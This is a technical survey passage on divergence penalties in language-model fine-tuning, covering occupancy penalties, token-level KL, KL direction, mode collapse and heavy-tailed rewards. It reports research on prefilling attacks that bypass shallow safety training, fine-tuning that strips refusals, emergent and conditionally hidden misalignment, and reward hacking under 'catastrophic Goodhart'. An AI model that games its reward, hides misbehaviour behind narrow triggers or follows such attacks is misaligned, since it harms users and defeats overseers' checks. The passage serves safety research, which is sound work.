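In the glucose simulation, the action penalty prevented the disastrous results of unpenalized training but left patients no better off than the reference did. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference looks close to it at every step, but over time it takes glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty also compares those levels, so it discourages the policy from reaching them. The choice of unit mattered much more in this simulation than the choice between KL and chi-squared. Replacing KL with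 chi-squared moved the occupancy result only from −48.9 to −47.6. In the traffic simulation, the occupancy penalty had only a small advantage.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that no penalty on the average f-divergence between actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward across all environments. A small example shows why. At each step, an agent may slip from a good state into a bad one that it can never leave. The reference slips with probability 0.001 per step and the policy with probability 0.002, so the reverse KL at each step in the good state is about 0.0004 nats. After 1,000 steps, the reference has a 63% chance of being in the bad state and the policy an 86% chance. If both slip probabilities are ten times smaller and the run is ten times longer, these chances hardly change, but the KL per step falls tenfold.

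Their proof uses the same kind of trap. The proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference but also rewards the bad state. For any f-divergence and scaling the developer chooses, some environment has a horizon long enough for the gain in proxy reward to exceed the penalty. The penalized objective then rises while the true reward falls.

The argument depends on averaging over steps. In the example, the total reverse KL over the whole run is about 0.17 nats for both the short and the long version. Capping that total also limits how far the occupancy measure can move, because discarding information about a run never increases KL. But harmless differences also add to the total. Change C, the swap of two wordings, has a reverse KL of 0.208 nats per reply, so making it in 100 separate replies would use about 21 nats, more than the larger budget in the teacher experiment.

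For single-turn chat, the choice between actions and occupancy makes no difference. The state is the user's prompt, and the policy has no influence over which prompts arrive. If a prompt x has probability p(x), the ratio of the two occupancy measures is

p(x) P(y given x) / ( p(x) Q(y given x) ) = P(y given x) / Q(y given x).

The prompt's probability cancels and leaves the ratio that the ordinary penalty already uses. This no longer works once a model holds a longer conversation or uses tools, because its actions then change the inputs it receives next. An agent that skips a backup early in a task may much later have a damaged file and no copy, a state the reference would rarely reach.

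Occupancy penalties are harder to use, however. Developers can read action probabilities from the two models, but they have to estimate occupancy from runs. To do this, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate network to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference's. The overseer of a language agent must also decide what counts as a state. Full transcripts almost never repeat, so a usable description would probably have to be coarser, such as which files the agent has changed and which permissions it holds. The choice of what to compare also affects the results. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared states without actions, KL gave a better result in the pandemic simulation (−10.24) but very unstable ones in traffic.

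### Averaging over tokens

A reply is also a sequence of actions, one token per step. The KL between two models' distributions over whole replies equals the sum of the KLs at each token position, averaged over the replies the policy writes. Many people divide this sum by the number of tokens, which can make a change at a few decisive positions look negligible.

Safety training appears to produce such a change. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a pre-written harmful answer. They measured the KL between the two versions' next-token predictions at every position in the answer and found that it was much higher in the first few tokens than later on. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot"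 or "I apologize", and a base model that starts with such words mostly refuses as well. When the researchers made the Llama base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

Suppose two models differ by 2 nats at each of the first five tokens of a 325-token reply and not at all afterwards. The total is 10 nats, but the average is 0.03 nats per token. For a similar reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to focus on the total. When they lengthened the teacher's conversations without raising the KL budget, the average KL per token fell, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20.

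Fine-tuning can also undo safety training fastest at the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The KL from the original model grew most at the first tokens. When they fine-tuned with a constraint that was strong on the first five tokens and weak on the rest, the harmful rate at the end of training was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. The constraint usually reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, although Llama's accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it.

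Protecting the first tokens of a reply does not help if an attacker writes them. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. A reverse KL computed on the policy's own replies would barely reflect this weakness, because a policy that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never writes the harmful beginning. An overseer who wants to compare how models continue after a harmful beginning has to supply it, as Qi and colleagues did. They also trained Llama to return to a refusal after as many as 100 harmful tokens, which increased its KL from the base model at later positions and cut the success rate of the 40-token attack to 4.5%.

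Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with standard direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Between positions 20 and 100, staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines internal states instead of output probabilities. Even deep inside a harmful reply, these states separate harmful from harmless text, most clearly when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model's next-token probabilities can therefore understate how much information its internal states contain about whether a text is harmful.

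### Which prompts the penalty covers

Every penalty is also an average over some set of prompts, and training can change a model's behavior on prompts outside that set. The clearest cases come from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes the original example, in which models that learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

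The simplest option is to compute the penalty on the fine-tuning data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, using the model before fine-tuning as the reference. It then measured how often the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to general questions and to held-out questions like those in the training data.

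| Fine-tuning data | General questions: no penalty | General questions: KL | Questions like the training data: no penalty | Questions like the training data: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut general misalignment by about nine tenths, although it covered none of the general questions. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it cut general misalignment after legal training from 40.8% to 5.8%. Each figure comes from a single run. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activations in similar directions on training and evaluation prompts. This may explain the result, because if the shift is largely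 shared, limiting it on the training prompts should limit it elsewhere too.

However, the penalty also makes it harder for the model to learn the task the developer wants. The two right-hand columns show this for the harmful tasks, which stand in here for any narrow behaviour a developer might want. Kaczér and colleagues found a larger effect on algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions of these problems, but fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached only 0% or 1%. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, where the original model scored 0%, the penalized model 44.6% and the unpenalized model 41.6%. Kaczér and colleagues consider it an open question how much the penalty hinders learning on realistic tasks.

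A developer can avoid some of this conflict by computing the penalty on separate prompts. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and applied a KL penalty on about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. For a given level of performance on the medical task, this kept more of the model's general good behaviour than most other methods they tried. Simply adding the same examples to the training data did not improve general alignment. One likely reason is that a KL penalty compares the full distribution over next tokens at each position, while ordinary training uses only the token that appears in the example.

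Separate prompts may protect only the topics they resemble. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model became more likely to confirm wrong answers, in mathematics and on unrelated topics such as capital cities. To counter this, the researchers tried examples of an assistant correcting users on various subjects. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to those problems. The results varied a good deal across the six training runs, but they suggest that the penalty's prompts should include topics close to the new task.

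That advice brings back part of the conflict with learning. A developer who wants a model to calculate divisors but not to flatter users can handle this by choosing prompts on the same topic that the reference already answers as desired, such as ones where a user proposes a wrong divisor. But the developer then has to guess which bad habit the training data might teach.

Evidence about emergent misalignment is sensitive to details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in reply length explained most of the effect. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

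A model that looks clean on a broad set of prompts may still misbehave on a narrow one. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On standard questions, less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, as in a coding task. Further training does not reliably remove such behaviour. Some models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained code-related cues.

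The researchers did not test a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether one would leave the same hidden behaviour. But their results show how an average over prompts can mislead. If a policy differs from its reference by 2 nats on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the others, the average is 0.002 nats. An overseer can make such a change visible by reporting the divergence separately for each group of prompts, including one that imitates the format and subject of the fine-tuning data.

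## Choosing the direction of KL in a training penalty

After choosing a reference, a set of prompts and a unit of comparison, a developer still has to choose the direction of the KL penalty. Reverse KL is the default, but forward KL looks attractive to anyone worried about lost behaviour, such as the refusals in change B. Because training trades the penalty off against the reward, comparing the two directions requires finding, for each one, the policy that maximizes the reward minus β times the KL in that direction.

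### The best policy under each penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive both answers. For reverse KL, the answer is the formula given earlier, P*(y) = Q(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z. They prove it by merging the reward and the penalty into a single sum:

E r(y) − β KL(P ‖ Q) = −β Σ P(y) [ ln( P(y)/Q(y) ) − r(y)/β ] = −β KL(P ‖ P*) + β ln Z.

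The term β ln Z does not depend on the policy P, and a KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when P equals P*.

With forward KL, the objective is

Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ Q(y) ln( Q(y)/P(y) ).

Giving output y slightly more probability raises this at the rate r(y) + β Q(y)/P(y). At the optimum the rate must be the same for every output the reference produces, because otherwise moving probability from an output with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the result. Calling the common rate λ and solving for P gives

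P*(y) = β Q(y) / ( λ − r(y) ).

Here λ must exceed the highest reward. As λ rises from that point, the sum of the probabilities falls from infinity toward zero, so it equals one at exactly one value of λ. There is no general formula for λ, but a computer can find it quickly.

Suppose the reference chooses between two behaviours with probability 0.5 each, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. Under reverse KL, the odds in favour of the better behaviour are again about 22,000 to 1, which leaves the other with about 0.005%. Under forward KL, λ has to satisfy

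0.05/(λ − 1) + 0.05/λ = 1.

The solution is λ = 1.0525, so the second behaviour keeps a probability of 0.05/1.0525, or about 4.8%. The next table gives this probability for other values of β.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10^-44 | 0.0050 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10^-435 | 0.00050 |

At β = 1, the two penalties give nearly the same result. For small β, the probability left under forward KL shrinks in proportion to β, while under reverse KL it shrinks exponentially.

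*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a reverse KL penalty leaves some probability on every action the reference can take, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but a behaviour with probability 5 × 10^-435 has effectively disappeared. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful description. Maximizing expected reward pushes probability toward the best outcome, and the KL term only counteracts this, so the result depends on how well the developer tunes β.

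Whether the leftover probability is desirable depends on the behaviour. If the reward model undervalues a refusal that the developer wants to keep, forward KL helps to preserve it. If the low-reward behaviour is a harmful one that the reference model already shows, the forward penalty leaves about 47,500 harmful replies a day at β = 0.1 and a million queries a day, compared with about 45 under the reverse penalty.

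### New acts that earn a high reward

Forward KL's more serious weakness as a safety measure is that an act the reference never takes adds nothing directly to the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if such an act earns more reward than everything the reference does, the optimal policy can give it most of the probability.

In this example, the policy can choose the destructive command as well as the two behaviours above. The reference gives the command a probability of one in a million, but a flawed reward model scores it at 2. With a forward KL penalty and β = 0.1, λ is just above 2. The two original behaviours get probabilities of 0.05/(2 − 1) = 0.05 and 0.05/2 = 0.025, and the command gets the remaining 0.925. The command's probability would be about the same if its reference probability were one in a trillion, or zero.

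Reverse KL multiplies the command's reference probability by e^20 and then normalizes, which gives 4.2%, still a disastrous result. But here the reference probability matters. If it had been one in a trillion, the command would have ended up at about 4 in 100 million. Raising β also helps much more than with forward KL. At β = 0.2 and a reference probability of one in a million, the command falls to 0.03% under reverse KL and to 85% under forward KL. A developer who adopts forward KL to protect refusals therefore needs some other limit on new acts.

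### The Bayesian case for reverse KL

Bayes' rule updates a prior belief on new evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then rescaling so that the results sum to one. The optimal policy under reverse KL has the same form. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and dividing by Z rescales the results.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) argues for the penalty on this basis. It observes that reinforcement learning without a penalty is a flawed objective for a language model because it leads to "distribution collapse". With the penalty, training amounts to variational inference, a standard technique that approximates a target distribution by minimizing a KL from it, because maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(P ‖ P*), as derived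 above.

The Bayesian form has practical advantages. The odds between two outputs depend only on their rewards and reference probabilities. In the example with the destructive command, the odds between the two ordinary behaviours stay at 22,000:1 under reverse KL whether or not the command is available. Under forward KL, adding the command changes their odds from 20:1 to 2:1, because it raises λ for every output. Rewards also combine like independent evidence. If a developer trains on one reward, then uses the resulting policy as the reference for training on another, the result is the same policy that training on the sum of the rewards would have produced, provided β is the same and both rounds reach their optimum. Forward KL does not generally have this property.

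The Bayesian analogy is weakest at the likelihood, because a reward is not evidence in the ordinary sense and β determines how much confidence to place in it. At β = 0.1, a one-point difference in reward counts as 22,000-to-1 evidence for the higher-scoring response. A reward model trained on human choices is unlikely to deserve that much trust. The Bayesian reading supports the usual direction of the penalty, but suggests that many developers set β too low.

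### Does reverse KL cause the loss of diversity?

People often criticize reverse KL for being "mode-seeking". The textbook example fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps. Minimizing reverse KL, KL(fitted ‖ target), places the curve over one hump, while minimizing forward KL, KL(target ‖ fitted), stretches it across both. Many people infer that a reverse KL penalty makes a language model drop some of its behaviours and that a forward KL penalty would keep them.

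*ARMOR* uses this idea to explain a failure in mathematical reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has no KL penalty, and stopped just before its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems began to fall. They then resumed training with various penalties, using that best checkpoint as the reference. Without a penalty, the validation score fell at once while the reward on the training problems kept rising. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the validation score improved briefly before it fell. With β at 1.0, the score stayed stable, but the model stopped improving.

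The researchers also measured both KLs after 100 steps and found that raising β sharply reduced reverse KL, while forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately high. They conclude that the policy had narrowed to a few "shortcut" solutions that the reference already used, and had lost others.

A reverse KL penalty permits this because dropping half of what the reference does raises reverse KL only to 0.69. At β = 0.1, the penalty is therefore 0.07. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, dropping the worse behaviour raises the average reward by 0.5, which is much more than the penalty. At β = 1, the penalty would be 0.69, which is more than the reward gained by dropping the behaviour completely.

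Still, the experiment is weak evidence against reverse KL in particular. *ARMOR*'s main runs estimated the penalty with the k3 formula. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) shows that k3 has the gradient of forward KL when used directly as a loss. *ARMOR* also tried a formula with the gradient of reverse KL and found the same trade-off between collapse and stagnation, so the direction of KL was probably not the main cause of that trade-off.

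*ARMOR* replaces the penalty with a single change that was enough to stabilize training. For each training question, the researchers add one correct answer sampled from the reference to the policy's own answers, so the policy keeps learning from solutions it might otherwise lose.

GX-Chen and colleagues reject the mode-seeking explanation more directly. In the two-hump illustration, the bell curve misses one hump because it can form only one. A language model can represent distributions with many humps, and when they repeated the illustration with a flexible model, minimizing either KL recovered both humps. They also proved that training with a forward KL penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target, so the "mass-covering" intuition does not automatically apply to the penalty.

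They look for the cause in the target instead. Under reverse KL, the optimal policy satisfies

ln( P*(y₁)/P*(y₂) ) = ln( Q(y₁)/Q(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes that answer e^100, or roughly 10^43, times as likely as the other. A trivial difference in a reward model's scores is enough to practically eliminate an answer that is almost as good.

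If two answers have the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the reference policy. Lowering β does not change those odds, and neither does using forward KL. When the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer is more likely after training. In one simulation, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the better one's log-probability under the reference policy was 1.90 nats lower. The formula predicts that the better answer becomes the more likely one when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the trained policy did switch to it between 0.15 and 0.10.

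The researchers then asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the original model had favoured. The formula explains why training did not make the two answers equally likely, but it does not fully explain the collapse. The optimal policy would have kept the original odds, so it would never have preferred 2. The training process must have removed some of the diversity.

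Their fix is to change the rewards. Every answer above a quality threshold gets the reward

r(z) + β ( ln Q(z) − ln Q(y) ),

where z is the good answer that the reference finds most likely. If an answer has probability 0.60 in the reference, its rewording has 0.30, both earn a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the rewording's reward rises to 1.07. The optimal policy then gives both the same probability. In the task with two numbers, many runs kept a nearly even split. On creative questions for Qwen3-1.7B, the average number of distinct answers was 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each reply against others to the same prompt. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward KL result stands out.

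The new reward creates a safety risk because it cancels the penalty's dependence on the reference for every answer above the threshold. If a reward model mistakenly gives a high score to a bizarre reply that the reference would almost never write, the target makes that reply as likely as a good ordinary one. The method is therefore better suited to problems with reliable checks than to rewards learned from human preferences.

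### How forward KL and JS can fail

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper says that under common settings, both directions of KL tend to define targets that concentrate on a single high-reward region. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (October 2026), Huang, Xu and Li give a proof with explicit thresholds for this. They divide a model's replies into "strategies", groups that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. In their tests on mathematics problems, these groups matched recognizable solution methods.

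Let Δ be the difference in reward between the best strategy and the next best, and let q be the reference's probability for the best one. The optimal policy gives the best strategy a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever Δ/β reaches

ln( (1 − q)(1 − ε)/(qε) ) for reverse KL, (1 − q)/ε for forward KL, and (ln 2)/ε for JS.

If the reference uses four strategies equally often, the thresholds are as follows.

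| Penalty | Δ/β for 95% on one strategy | Δ/β for 99% | Reward gap for 95% at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 4.0 | 5.7 | 0.004 |
| Forward KL | 15 | 75 | 0.015 |
| JS | 13.9 | 69.3 | 0.014 |

These values are sufficient for concentration, though forward KL and JS may concentrate somewhat earlier. Forward KL and JS tolerate larger reward gaps than reverse KL, but at β = 0.001 a gap of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough to overcome all three penalties. The thresholds can be calculated directly from the penalized objective. Assuming that strategies have fixed rewards is a stronger step, which Huang, Xu and Li justify only for a limited number of training steps and certain learning rates.

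Their experiments are consistent with the proof. Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% on the AIME 2026 problems after training with GRPO, 43.3% with an added KL penalty and 40.0% with an added JS penalty. Accuracy eventually collapsed in all the baseline runs on this benchmark. The researchers' alternative, Mesh Learning, reached 56.7%. It prompts the model to try four solution methods for each problem and penalizes the KL from a uniform distribution over the methods to one based on how much each has grown since training began. Because this KL compares methods instead of whole replies, it discourages one method from crowding out the others without penalizing improvement in all of them.

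Concentrating on one strategy does not always hurt accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li exempt GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, from their prediction of collapse, because a model can do well without many strategies when there are only four possible answers. They also cite *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) as finding that forward KL and JS preserve more diverse solutions. This is compatible with the proof, since a penalty can preserve more diversity than reverse KL at moderate reward gaps and still fail at large ones.

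### Training with other divergences

Researchers were already testing alternatives to reverse KL in 2023. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. Rearranging it gives

r(y) = β ln( P*(y)/Q(y) ) + β ln Z.

For two replies to the same prompt, the last term cancels. A developer can therefore express a preference between them through the policy's own probabilities, without training a separate reward model. In *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), Wang and colleagues extended this to other f-divergences and called the result f-DPO. For a suitable function f, the relation becomes

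r(y) = β f′( P*(y)/Q(y) ) + λ,

where f′ is the derivative of f. Choosing f = −ln t gives r(y) = λ − β Q(y)/P*(y), the forward KL solution again. As Wu and colleagues describe the experiments, other divergences could increase diversity, but f-DPO had no theoretical guarantee of performance.

Wu and colleagues showed in 2026 that when a developer collects human preferences round by round, the total shortfall from the best penalized policy grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any f-divergence that meets their conditions. The conditions cover both KLs and JS but exclude total variation and pure chi-squared, for which the formula can fail when the best policy gives some output a probability of exactly zero.

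The choice of divergence affects a constant that multiplies the bound. For reverse KL the constant is 1. For forward KL it is at least 1, and its definition implies that it equals the largest factor by which an optimal policy raises any output's probability, across all the rewards considered. If those include the flawed reward in the example with the destructive command, the factor is about 925,000. A looser bound does not prove that forward KL performs worse in practice. The theory also measures each penalty against its own best policy, so it does not show which of those policies people would prefer.

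Zhang and Ba compared the two directions by training Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and testing it on seven datasets. Average accuracy was 42.3% with a forward KL penalty and 36.4% with a reverse one. Forward KL also kept the model's choice of tokens more random for most of training. But when they added a term that shifts probability from the most likely tokens to the rest, accuracy with reverse KL rose to 42.5%, while accuracy with forward KL barely changed. The advantage of forward KL in this experiment may therefore have come mainly from the extra randomness, which a developer can add in other ways.

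Their reference was also a moving average of the policy's own weights rather than a fixed, trusted model. This improved accuracy, but a penalty of this kind does not stop gradual movement away from the original model, because the reference slowly follows the policy. A developer who uses one should also record the KL from a fixed reference.

### Which KL predicts forgetting

A policy can also lose abilities unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts this loss. They trained a small network to recognize images of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Because any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, many output distributions solved the task perfectly. They recorded how far the network's outputs moved on the digits and how much accuracy it lost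 on the clothing.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains.

| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Size of weight changes, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

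Forward KL predicted forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, which used a toy network, although they say that no other measure approached it. In their language model experiments, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Forward KL is the better choice for a developer who can monitor only one direction, but the evidence for preferring it is thin. KL measured only on the new task's prompts also predicted losses in the model's old abilities. This result is more useful, because nobody can test all of those abilities in a large model.

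The same study helps explain why some developers train without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either by imitating example answers or by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. At the same level of performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own outputs and strengthens the successful ones, so each update builds on what the model already does. Under simplifying assumptions, including a reward of either 0 or 1, they proved that, of all the policies that earn full reward, this process reaches the one with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model.

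They could also calculate the labels that solve the toy task with the least possible KL. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting depended on how far the final distribution had moved, whichever training method produced it.

### Reasoning models with little or no penalty

Developers of reasoning models have moved away from strong penalties. *ARMOR* reports that DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001 and that DAPO removed the penalty. In experiments from October 2026, Huang, Xu and Li still treat GRPO without a KL penalty as a standard baseline. Weakening or removing the penalty is attractive because it can raise accuracy on the task, as in the earlier Qwen2.5-3B experiment on MATH.

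Zhang and Ba note that large-scale training runs still commonly include a KL penalty. When they updated all of a model's weights, they needed a small positive β to prevent training from collapsing.

A KL penalty with β = 0.001 may steady training, but it leaves the policy free to adopt almost any reply that earns the reward. In the plain form of the objective, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy makes the correct answer more likely than the wrong one unless it is e^1000 times less likely under the reference. For comparison, a 500-token reply in which every token has probability one half is only about e^347 times less likely than a certain one. The danger remains even when answers can be checked, because *ARMOR*'s validation scores fell while the model was getting more of its training problems right. When β is this small, an overseer should measure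 KL in both directions against a fixed reference during training.

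## Penalizing rare and extreme behaviour

KL is little help when the danger lies in a rare act. If a policy takes an act with probability α and the reference takes it with probability q, reverse KL is roughly α ln(α/q) − α. The act raises the average reward by α times the extra reward it earns. The penalty stays small because it depends on α/q only through a logarithm, while the extra reward has no upper limit. In change A, where the destructive command becomes a thousand times as likely, reverse KL is 0.0059. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.0006, so the gain from change A exceeds the penalty once the reward model overrates the command by more than 0.6 points.

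### Heavy-tailed rewards

How much reward a small KL budget can buy depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. Suppose someone samples many replies from the reference and records the reward of each. Kwa and colleagues call the distribution of these rewards heavy-tailed if

e^(ax) × (probability of a reward above x) → ∞ as x grows, for every a > 0.

A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

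The central theorem of *Catastrophic Goodhart* is that when the reference's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small reverse KL. The proof constructs such a policy by evenly scaling up the probabilities of all replies that score above a high threshold t until they add up to c/t. Because each of these replies scores more than t, the average reward rises by about c or more. If the reference exceeds t with probability q, reverse KL is at most about (c/t) ln(1/q). With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this bound shrinks to zero as t rises.

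The table applies this recipe with c = 10 to two references. One has a heavy tail, with rewards exceeding t with probability 1/t³, and the other has a light tail, where that probability is e^−t.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Reverse KL, heavy tail | Reverse KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10 |

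The average reward rises by at least 10 in every row. With the light tail, this recipe produces a divergence of about 10 nats at every threshold, and any policy with the same gain needs at least about 7.6 nats. With the heavy tail, the divergence falls towards zero as the policy shifts to rarer and more extreme replies.

A larger β does not solve the problem. The best policy under reverse KL divides by a constant Z, which is the reference's average of exp(r/β). With a heavy tail that average is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum. (Strictly, a model with a length limit has finitely many replies, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed. The theorem matters in practice if that maximum is very high.)

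This would be harmless if the extreme rewards were deserved. Kwa and colleagues therefore write the reward as V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the reward model's error. They prove that a small KL can raise the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. For example, if V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.1 nats can raise its average by at most 0.45, and a KL of 0.001 nats by at most 0.045. So when V is light-tailed and X is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous reward with almost no KL, and nearly all of the gain is error. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

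The theorem shows that such policies exist. Training may not find them, but Kwa and colleagues expect a fixed KL budget to push it towards them. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it cheats, and how extreme the cheating is. Once cheating provides most of the reward, the policy loses less reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary replies than by cheating less often.

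Limiting the reward removes this danger. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, an act that the policy takes 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the expected reward. But limits can distort a reward that should vary widely. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped profits, whose biggest losses could grow without lowering its reward.

### What light tails guarantee

The same paper also proves that optimizing the flawed reward can work. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as β falls to zero.

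Independence is a strong condition, because it requires the reward model's errors to be unrelated to how good a reply is. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it, and they show that a weaker condition is not enough. In their example V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every value of V, but has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and vanishes everywhere else. Selecting for ever higher rewards then picks out mediocre replies with large errors, since those outnumber the truly excellent ones. (The paper gives the limit of V as 0. The calculation actually leads to 1, but the point stands, because V could in principle go much higher.)

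To find out which kind of tail occurs in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model with Starling. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for sequences that Starling overrates also found nothing extreme, with a highest score of 2.24. Using that sequence 1% of the time gives a divergence of 13.35 nats, as in the earlier calculation, but raises the average reward by only 0.026. With the same divergence, a policy could always give a reply that ranks in the top 1 in 630,000 of the reference's replies by reward.

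This is good evidence that a heavy tail was not a practical problem for those two models. The evidence is weaker for larger reward models and for agents whose reward is money, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Reward hacking can also occur with light tails. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a reward model too hard lowers true quality, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality.

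### The case for chi-squared

Chi-squared handles the heavy-tailed example much better. Its cost for a rare act is about α²/q, which for the reference with the 1/t³ tail is 100,000 at a threshold of 1,000 and 10 million at a threshold of 100,000. Extreme replies become more expensive as they become rarer. More generally, for any quantity with standard deviation σ under the reference,

(average under the policy) − (average under the reference) ≤ σ √χ².

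A small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small change in the average reward if the reward's variance is finite. The guarantee can fail for heavier tails, such as 1/t^1.5, where the variance is infinite.

Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared to say when a higher training reward means a better policy. They call the training reward a proxy for the true reward, which nobody can write down. Their theorem is

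G_true / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) [ G_proxy / σ_proxy − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ].

G_true is the policy's gain over the reference in true reward, and G_proxy is its gain in proxy reward. Dividing these gains by σ_true and σ_proxy, the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference, puts them on the same scale. The correlation ρ between the two rewards is also measured under the reference and must be positive. The χ² term is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the policy and the reference.

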